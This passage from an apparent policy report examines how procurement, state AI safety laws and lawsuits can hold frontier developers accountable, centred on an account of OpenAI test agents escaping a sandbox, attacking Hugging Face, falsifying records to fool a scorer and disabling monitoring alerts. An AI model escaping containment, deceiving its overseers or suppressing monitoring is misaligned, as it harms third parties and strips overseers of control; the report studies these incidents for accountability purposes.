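The estimate of several billion dollars was Anthropic's own, and the worst did not happen. By the time of the September ruling, the company's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion, and the D.C. Circuit doubted that the designation had done much harm to its reputation. Lin had discounted similar evidence of growth because she suspended the president's order, Hegseth's boycott and the first designation on 26 March. But the second designation stayed in force throughout. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the appeals court refused to suspend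 it on 8 April, citing an active military conflict. Anthropic's growth therefore suggests that it could withstand a ban confined to Pentagon work, but does not show how it would have fared under the wider boycott.

### Using purchasing power to remove safeguards

The Pentagon used its purchasing power to press Anthropic to remove limits on its model, and no evaluation body was in charge. This matters to people who want governments to make AI safer through public contracts, because a buyer can use the same clauses and the same threat of exclusion for any aim, and that aim can change when the government does.

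An evaluation body could have helped with two of the questions in dispute by testing how often Claude misidentifies a target and having engineers check whether Anthropic can alter an installed model. The second question needed only a technical explanation, but Anthropic had no chance to give one before the designation because it did not know the government's grounds. No test could have settled the remaining political question of whether a private company should be able to refuse a lawful military use.

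The D.C. Circuit's ruling also creates a problem for evaluators. If training a model to refuse requests can count as manipulation, a developer that strengthens its safeguards on an evaluator's advice might give an agency grounds to exclude it. The agency would still have to find that exclusion was necessary for national security and that no milder measure was reasonably available. But the court deferred heavily to Hegseth on both points, which may make developers' lawyers wary of such advice.

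### Evaluation as a condition of purchase

The same contract terms could support independent testing. An agency could agree to buy a model only if the developer:

- gives a body such as CAISI access to it, with safeguards removed, for a minimum period before delivery;
- reports serious incidents within a fixed number of days;
- lets auditors see relevant logs and interview staff.

These terms would give an evaluator rights that METR had to negotiate for after the attack on Hugging Face. If the developer broke the terms, the agency could refuse payment or end the contract, so the evaluator would not need enforcement powers of its own.

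Parts of this already exist in the United States, such as FedRAMP certification. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers also test each new version of Claude before approving it for use. They give it prompts that resemble the military's real tasks and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests. These testers are in a stronger position than CAISI or AISI is under a voluntary agreement, because the Pentagon does not use a version that hasn't been tested.

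But the Pentagon tests whether a model suits its own purposes, not whether the model is safe to release to the public. It also used Claude Gov, a special version of Claude. A condition that covered only the version an agency buys would let the developer release a more dangerous one to everyone else or use an untested one internally. To improve public safety, a purchasing rule would have to cover the developer's most capable models, whether or not the government wanted to buy them.

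Civilian agencies may move in this direction through CAISI's agreement to help the General Services Administration assess AI tools, although the agreement does not make CAISI evaluations compulsory. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. In Britain, ministers could use an AISI finding as evidence for excluding a supplier under the Procurement Act 2023, but that power does not in itself oblige anyone to let AISI test a model.

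### When a purchasing condition would work

A single contract gives an agency little leverage over a large developer. Suppose independent testing costs a company $50 million a year, mostly through delays, and the company makes a profit of 30 cents on each dollar of sales (an invented margin). If refusing the testing lost it only a $100 million contract, it would give up $30 million in profit, so it would refuse. If refusing also lost it $2 billion of sales to government contractors, it would give up another $600 million, so it would agree. A rule for all federal purchases, extended to contractors, would therefore have far more effect than a clause in one agency's contract.

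A developer's willingness to comply also depends on what it would have to give up. Anthropic was prepared to lose billions because it saw the two limits as part of its founding purpose. A few weeks of testing would rarely conflict with a developer's principles in that way, and it might help the company sell to cautious customers. Developers would be more likely to resist a condition that let auditors see trade secrets or gave an evaluator control over the launch date.

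Governments also want the best models, so they find it hard to exclude a supplier. On 7 April, five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced Mythos. Ten days later, Amodei was discussing cooperation with senior White House officials. According to news reports from around that time, cited by the California court, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, were starting to use the model. A developer with a clear technical lead can expect governments to keep seeking its models even if it turns down an evaluation clause.

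The threat is more believable when several companies offer models of similar quality and at least one accepts the condition. The Pentagon was in that position in February, with OpenAI and xAI ready to sign. An agency that wanted independent testing could use the same competition if it did not waive the requirement for the winning company. Congress could make waivers harder to grant by requiring the agency to publish its reasons for each one.

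A company also needs to know that it will remain a supplier if it meets the condition. In February Hegseth told Anthropic that it could avoid the designation by accepting his clause. His lawyers later argued that the company might tamper with its models whatever the contract said. The California court took this as a concession that signing would not have protected Anthropic. Officials may have thought of this argument only afterwards, but another supplier could reasonably doubt that signing would protect it. An evaluation clause can avoid that doubt if it names the tests, sets the standard in advance and lets a supplier that meets it challenge an exclusion before the ban takes effect.

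## State disclosure laws: California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that makes frontier developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. These laws apply to every large developer, so they are harder to avoid than the conditions in a government contract, which a developer can escape by giving up the contract. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The other two start in 2027. SB 53 lets California penalise a large developer that breaks its own published safety rules, but it does not let state officials test a model or block its release.

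### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year are "large frontier developers" and have extra duties. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

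Most of those duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the law defines narrowly as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades its developer's or user's control.

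A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework explains how the company decides whether a model has become dangerous, what it does if so, how it protects model weights, how it uses outside evaluators and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

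Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the day of its release. In it, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the originals for five years. About every three months, they send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use.

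Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count as critical safety incidents only if someone is hurt or killed. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and doesn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

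Under these definitions, OpenAI may not have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The attack injured nobody. California could argue that the agents subverted OpenAI's controls when they escaped a sandbox and falsified records of their actions, and that the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. OpenAI could reply by citing METR's finding that the agents falsified records only in small trials, mainly to fool an automated scorer. Incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so outsiders cannot use it to find out whether OpenAI filed one. From 2027 the office will give the legislature an annual summary that names no companies.

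SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting that it is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, whether they tell the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague who can act on the problem. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

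SB 53's list of people an employee may tell does not include outside evaluators. Its new protections would cover a report to the attorney general, but not the kind of contact with outside safety organisations that Mikita Balesni said OpenAI had objected to.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers must also publish release reports and report incidents.

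### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that became law the following March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The changes brought it close to California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that they also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and later ones up to $3 million instead of $30 million. Illinois copied much of this model in July 2026 and added a duty to hire an outside auditor.

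| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Revenue threshold for a large developer | $500m | $500m | $500m |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New state office | State emergency agency and attorney general |
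| Employee protection | Yes, for safety staff | No section on it | Yes |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1m | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The list of sections in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows the lack of employee protection in New York. For Illinois, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the penalties, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes protection for whistleblowers and confidential channels for their reports.

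No other state requires audits of this kind (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

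That is a stronger right to information than METR had at OpenAI, but an Illinois auditor has a narrower job. It checks whether companies comply with the disclosure rules and with what *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) calls "their own standards". An auditor could therefore find that a company had followed its framework even if the framework was poor.

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois forbids either side to have a financial interest in the other and bars fees that depend on the audit's result, but an auditor that wants to be rehired still has a reason to please the developer. Illinois could reduce this incentive by having a state agency assign auditors, much as researchers assigned them in the Gujarat experiment on pollution audits.

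### How a promise becomes enforceable

The White House's voluntary commitments of 2023 carried no penalty, but SB 53 penalizes companies that break the commitments in their own frameworks. If a company's framework says it will not release a model above a certain danger level without a particular safeguard, releasing such a model without that safeguard breaks the law. A materially false statement about following the framework also breaks the law, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

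Evaluators can check what developers disclose under these laws. If an institute finds that a model can help a novice make a pathogen, it can compare that result with the developer's own threshold, then compare the threshold with the safeguards the developer used. The institute cannot sue, but it can report its findings to the attorney general, whose lawyers would otherwise have trouble judging what the model can do. Employees can supply facts about the company's conduct that no test of the model would reveal.

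SB 53 does not give evaluators access to models. A developer could truthfully write in its release report that no outsider tested the model, which might embarrass it but would not in itself violate the law. An evaluation body may therefore have its best chance of securing access while a company is drafting or revising its framework. If the company promises in the framework, say, four weeks of outside testing before each major release, it must keep that promise until it changes the framework.

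### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card (the technical report published with the model), OpenAI said that this was the first model it was treating as "High" risk in cybersecurity, and that it had no definitive evidence the model reached that level.

The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by violating its own Preparedness Framework. The framework required special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding their capabilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release, according to Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026).

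OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the system card had clarified the intended meaning. According to OpenAI, the safeguards applied only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in indirect tests and that internal experts agreed, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

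Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the original wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release, and that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already ranked first at completing tasks autonomously.

A court would have to decide what the framework required on the day of release. OpenAI's sincerity might not be enough to win the case, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not breaches of a framework. OpenAI exposed itself to the complaint by classifying the model as High without proof that it had reached that level. But if the state penalised a company in that position, others might wait for proof before triggering their own safeguards.

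The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), which returned to the dispute in July after the Hugging Face attack, mentions no enforcement action. California sued OpenAI over that attack in November, alleging public nuisance and unfair competition. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* mentions no claim under SB 53.

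The attack weakened OpenAI's February defence for its newer models, because those models had reportedly worked on their own for days. It also led to a second allegation, concerning the framework's commitment that OpenAI will "halt further development" of a model that reaches the "Critical" level until it has specified suitable safeguards. One way to reach that level in cybersecurity is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models had reached it. But he noted that the framework refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the attack had shown that the models could exploit all of these. OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether it thought the models were Critical.

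### Vague promises, weaker frameworks and small fines

Both disputes depended on wording that OpenAI wrote itself. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover but sets no minimum standard for what the framework says about them. A company that promises to "halt further development" at a defined threshold takes a legal risk that a company promising "appropriate measures" largely avoids. Johnston said the law requires companies to do little more than write a safety plan of their choice and be honest about it. Publication puts some pressure on companies, because customers and journalists can compare their plans, but the company with the most precise plan is still the easiest to catch violating it.

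A developer can also weaken its promises if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The justification does not have to be a good one. Read literally, the law would let a developer revise its framework, release a model the next day and publish the revision four weeks later. The attorney general might argue that an unpublished revision cannot replace the published framework.

There is some evidence of change since SB 53 took effect. In February, OpenAI issued a clarification that, according to its critics, narrowed the circumstances in which its safeguards applied. The clarification appeared in a model's system card, not in OpenAI's framework. If it was a material change, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a modified framework and justify the change. In August, OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework because of the Hugging Face attack, so the rewrite is weak evidence of the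 law's influence. The existence of frameworks is also weak evidence, since the legislature itself noted that the major developers had already adopted them voluntarily.

The fines are small relative to revenue. A company just over the revenue threshold could be fined at most 0.2% of its annual revenue for one violation, and a larger company would lose a smaller share. The revenues in the table are illustrative.

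| Annual revenue | $1m penalty as a share | Time needed to take in $1m | $3m penalty as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500m | 0.2% | 17.5 hours | 0.6% |
| $5bn | 0.02% | 1 hour 45 minutes | 0.06% |
| $20bn | 0.005% | 26 minutes | 0.015% |

In the formula from the section on bargaining theory, a developer accepts a burden D only if D ≤ (q − r)L. Suppose the only sanction is a $1 million fine (L), a developer that breaches the law has a 50% chance of being fined (q = 0.5), and one that complies has no chance of being fined (r = 0). The developer will then spend at most $500,000 on complying, and postponing a major launch by a week could easily cost more than that.

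SB 53 does not say how to count violations, so the attorney general might be able to count several. Even 20 would cost a company with $5 billion in revenue only 0.4% of that revenue. The law therefore relies on what else a company could lose from a public breach, such as the trust of cautious customers or investors' confidence before a share sale. A lawsuit could also force the company to hand over internal documents. These losses could be far larger than the fine, but they depend on the attorney general's willingness to sue.

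Developers may accept such laws partly because complying costs them little. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reported. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress use the three state laws as the foundation for a federal law, which would override state rules on the same risks. It also proposes compulsory testing by CAISI before the most capable models are released, which would give CAISI the access it now has to request. CAISI could not block a release, however, and a developer could go ahead if the testing missed its deadline.

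### Federal attempts to override the state laws

Congress can override, or pre-empt, these state laws, but it has not done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and denied certain federal broadband funds to states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

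An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but federal pressure can still affect state legislation. In February the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill much like SB 53. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced a broader AI law in May, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules can implicitly override laws like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission lacks that power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

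The main proposals in Congress have come from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on their draft in June. Twelve days later, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze. In July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the kind of state law the bill is meant to address.

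In exchange, the July version offered stronger federal rules. A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would address vague promises. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a violation lasting 90 days could cost $90 million, or 1.8% of $5 billion in revenue. The largest developers would have to hire a government-licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions were adequate. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model.

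The main duties in all three laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the argument that inconsistent state rules are especially hard on small businesses has little force against them. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, made that argument at a debate on 1 December, and it is a reasonable worry about state technology laws in general. Supporters of pre-emption also argue that companies need one set of rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice, and a developer can meet all three incident deadlines by following the shortest.

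At the same debate, Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI", while EPIC's Alan Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). Trahan had already moved towards Butler's position on 19 November, when she released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force. Obernolte has not endorsed the changes, so she may have to proceed without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026).

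Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but their 56 Senate seats are short of the 60 votes most bills need there, and they lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. Unless Congress reaches a compromise or a court intervenes, SB 53 will stay in force and the New York and Illinois laws will take effect on 1 January. A revised federal law might let states go further, but each state would have to show that its rules were more protective.

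## Lawsuits and consumer-protection investigations

A state can act against a developer without a special AI law. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, using laws that apply to every business in the state. An evaluation body cannot bring such a case, but its findings can help either side.

### California's case against OpenAI

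Bonta is suing OpenAI Group, the company, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it, in San Francisco Superior Court. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes his two claims. He alleges that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. He also alleges that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people, and argues that the potential harm outweighs any social value of testing unsafely.

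The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of removing protections from dangerous models and running them in an environment they could escape, while assuring the public that it kept its tests under control. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reported a related allegation that OpenAI had failed to set up the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework called for.

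Removing the safeguards was not careless in itself, since AISI and CAISI also test models without them. Bonta's stronger point is that OpenAI did not contain or monitor the models well enough after removing the safeguards. A court order that banned all testing without safeguards would make evaluators' work harder.

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He notes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and alleges that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had got out. Part of this is supported by OpenAI's technical report, which discloses the alert of 27 June.

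According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly. The figure is OpenAI's own count of times it lost control, not of confirmed cyberattacks, and the company says it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. The state points to a June intrusion into an Australian government portal for health statistics.

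Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. With two defendants, the penalty would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as violations, but could reach $5 billion if it counted a million misled customers. NPR reported that the state was also asking for damages, but the complaint's title lists only penalties and court-ordered remedies.

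A court order could matter more than any money OpenAI has to pay. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says a judge could require better monitoring and other safeguards. He adds that discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, could produce a fuller account of the attack. Myrow cautions that a settlement before trial might prevent this.

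OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He denied that the company had obstructed the investigation and cited OpenAI's technical report and an independent report it had commissioned, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). He presumably meant METR's report, although METR took no fee for it. Bonta's figures for the agents on the message board and in the attack match METR's, so both sides are already relying on the same evaluation.

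OpenAI can argue that a judge has little left to order because it has since tightened its sandboxes and monitoring. But Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

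### Negligence and product liability

Bonta can sue on the public's behalf without proving that any particular Californian lost money. A person or company that wants compensation for an accident usually sues for negligence, which requires proving duty, breach, causation and harm. The table applies these four elements to an imaginary lawsuit by Hugging Face.

| Element | What Hugging Face would have to prove | What an evaluator's report could contribute |
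|---|---|---|
| Duty | OpenAI had to take care not to harm outsiders whom its tests put at foreseeable risk | An earlier finding that similar agents had escaped a sandbox |
| Breach | OpenAI took less care than a reasonable company would | Recommended safeguards, or evidence of what other developers do |
| Causation | Proper care would have prevented the attack, and the attack was a foreseeable result of carelessness | A reconstruction of how the agents got out and why they attacked |
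| Harm | Hugging Face suffered a real loss | A record of which systems the agents entered and what they did there |

One way to judge breach, proposed by the American judge Learned Hand in 1947, is to compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose better isolation for a hacking test costs $2 million and an escape would do $100 million of damage. If the developer has good reason to put the chance of an escape at 1%, the expected damage is $1 million, less than the isolation costs, and the developer can defend skipping it. If an evaluator has shown the developer that the chance is really 5%, the developer knows that the expected damage is $5 million, and skipping the isolation looks negligent.

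Evaluators can also influence what counts as reasonable care. If AISI published guidance on containing agents, a plaintiff's lawyer could ask why a developer had done less. Pusateri's remark about every major lab resembles a common reply, that the company did what others in its industry do. That helps a defendant but is not a complete defence. In 1932 Hand held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time.

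Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. OpenAI could use that testimony to show that it was no worse than its rivals, though a plaintiff could also use it to argue that the whole industry is careless.

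An ignored warning is especially damaging to a developer in court. When Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June, the state's Attorney General alleged that the company had disregarded repeated warnings from internal and outside experts. In California, a jury that finds conscious disregard for other people's safety can add punitive damages to the compensation. If OpenAI had left open the monitoring flaw that METR and Redwood reported to it, and agents had later used it to conceal an attack, their report would be very strong evidence for a plaintiff. Even without legal power, an evaluator can strengthen such evidence by putting its warning in writing, dating it and asking the developer to reply.

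METR's report on the Hugging Face attack would help a plaintiff less. It explains why the agents attacked, which bears on causation. But METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the subject most relevant to breach. OpenAI's lawyers could also challenge METR's reliance on an AI model for most of the analysis. A favourable evaluation can help the defence even if the tests were short and shallow, unless the evaluator states those limits clearly.

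Under strict product liability, the seller of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful. The defect can be a flawed design, a manufacturing mistake or a missing warning. For a design defect, the injured person often has to show that a safer design was feasible, and an evaluator could help by showing that another model does the same job with fewer dangerous answers. Courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. Strict liability also fits the Hugging Face attack badly, because the model behind most of it was an experiment that OpenAI had never sold.

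Florida's suit against OpenAI includes claims for negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). On 14 October eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia and violence. The victims in these cases are easier to identify than in California's suit over the Hugging Face hack, but causation is harder to establish, because troubled users usually have other problems that could have contributed to the harm. British Columbia has sued OpenAI for allegedly failing to report a school shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). It will probably also have to prove causation,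 by showing that a report could have prevented the shooting.

### Compulsory evidence-gathering

METR could see only what OpenAI agreed to show it, but law-enforcement agencies can demand documents and testimony, often before they decide whether to sue. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported that 15 attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, told OpenAI in August to keep everything related to the Hugging Face attack. Such a letter makes it much riskier for a company to delete documents, though it doesn't by itself give investigators any.

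The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, went further on 14 October, when it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, of more than 50 pages each. The demands cover safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Curi's (2026) *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. According to UA.News' *US FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives*, the agency said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but it has not confirmed whether OpenAI's leaders are among them.

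The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. If a developer falsely told customers that it constantly monitored its experimental agents, the FTC might have a case even if no customer had suffered a loss. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC has acted against companies that failed to take reasonable care of consumers' data, which is a useful precedent for acting against an AI lab with weak security. It is less clear how far the law covers an experimental agent that breaks into a stranger's computer, because the victim may never have been the developer's customer.

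These powers could fill some of the gaps in METR's account. FTC lawyers could ask why OpenAI's test continued after the June alert and compare internal messages with the company's public assurances. But the FTC normally keeps such material confidential during an investigation, so an evaluator might never see it. The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, though it can impose an order and seek penalties if the company later violates it.

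Companies can resist demands for documents. A company can ask the FTC to narrow its demand, and if the company still refuses, the FTC has to go to court. California met similar resistance. Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and says he received little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Suing gives him court-supervised discovery, which OpenAI will find harder to resist.

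An investigation can put pressure on a developer long before it reaches a conclusion. The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic on the day the company made its share-sale filing public, and Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives* reported that the company had warned investors to expect government attention. A company preparing to sell shares has a strong reason to settle doubts quickly, but it cannot be sure that better safety work will end the investigation. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also belongs to the White House's AI task force, so a developer may wonder how far politics influences the case.

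### How well liability deters

The main economic argument for liability is that a company which expects to pay for the harm it causes will spend money to prevent it. The regulator does not have to know which precautions work best, because the developer has a reason to find out. This argument is strongest for accidents that are fairly common, easy to trace and small enough for the company to pay for.

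A catastrophe would have none of those features. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm. A developer that expected to pay for all of the harm would spend up to $5 billion to remove the risk. The table uses invented figures to show how that incentive shrinks with each added difficulty.

| Added difficulty | Expected cost to the developer |
|---|---|
| None: it pays for all the harm | $5bn |
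| It can pay no more than $50bn before going bankrupt | $500m |
| Victims have only a one-in-five chance of proving causation | $100m |
| It pays eight years later, and discounts future costs by 10% a year | About $47m |

The expected harm to society is still $5 billion, but the developer now has a financial reason to spend less than 1% of that on prevention. Compulsory insurance could cover damages that a bankrupt developer couldn't pay, up to whatever limit insurers would accept. It would not make causation easier to prove, which would be a serious problem if, for example, a criminal used one company's model to plan an attack and another's to write the code.

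The delay is also a particular problem with AI, because developers release new models every few months. Myrow noted that FTC investigations can take years. By the time a court rules, the company may have replaced both the model and the people who tested it. A judge can grant a temporary order sooner, but only on evidence available by then. An evaluator's published findings may be some of the best early evidence.

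Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that juries should be able to award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. The company would then pay, while it still had the money, for the risk it took. But someone would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen. Evaluators could give evidence on this, but experts would disagree widely, and a jury would have little to check their estimates against.

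California's suit applies some of the same reasoning without that calculation. Bonta is using a limited attack to seek an order that would apply before agents reach a hospital or a power grid. Such an order would not depend on OpenAI's ability to pay for a catastrophe, but the state still has to persuade a judge that the danger continues.

### Whether fear of lawsuits makes developers secretive

A developer that lets evaluators in creates evidence that someone may later use against it. Two complaints suggest that this worry is justified. Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, including some that the company made voluntarily after the attack. On 12 November four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued five leading developers to try to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The Irreplaceable Education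 Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites an incident that Anthropic itself had reported a month earlier, in which one of its models sent a false tip to Philadelphia police.

Companies may respond to the threat of lawsuits by restricting their own investigations, as some have in cybersecurity. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed people who deal with data breaches for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often limit who may see an investigator's conclusions, and sometimes tell the investigator not to write a report, to keep the findings out of court. This makes it harder for the company to learn from the breach. AI developers could impose the same restrictions on evaluators they hire.

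But the threat of lawsuits has not so far stopped the largest developers from giving access. OpenAI announced its agreements with four evaluators on the day California sued, after weeks under a state subpoena. Anthropic widened METR's access in the month when the FTC sent its demands. Both had publicly promised more access, so backing out would have hurt their reputations. Legal caution could still be one reason they limit what evaluators may publish.

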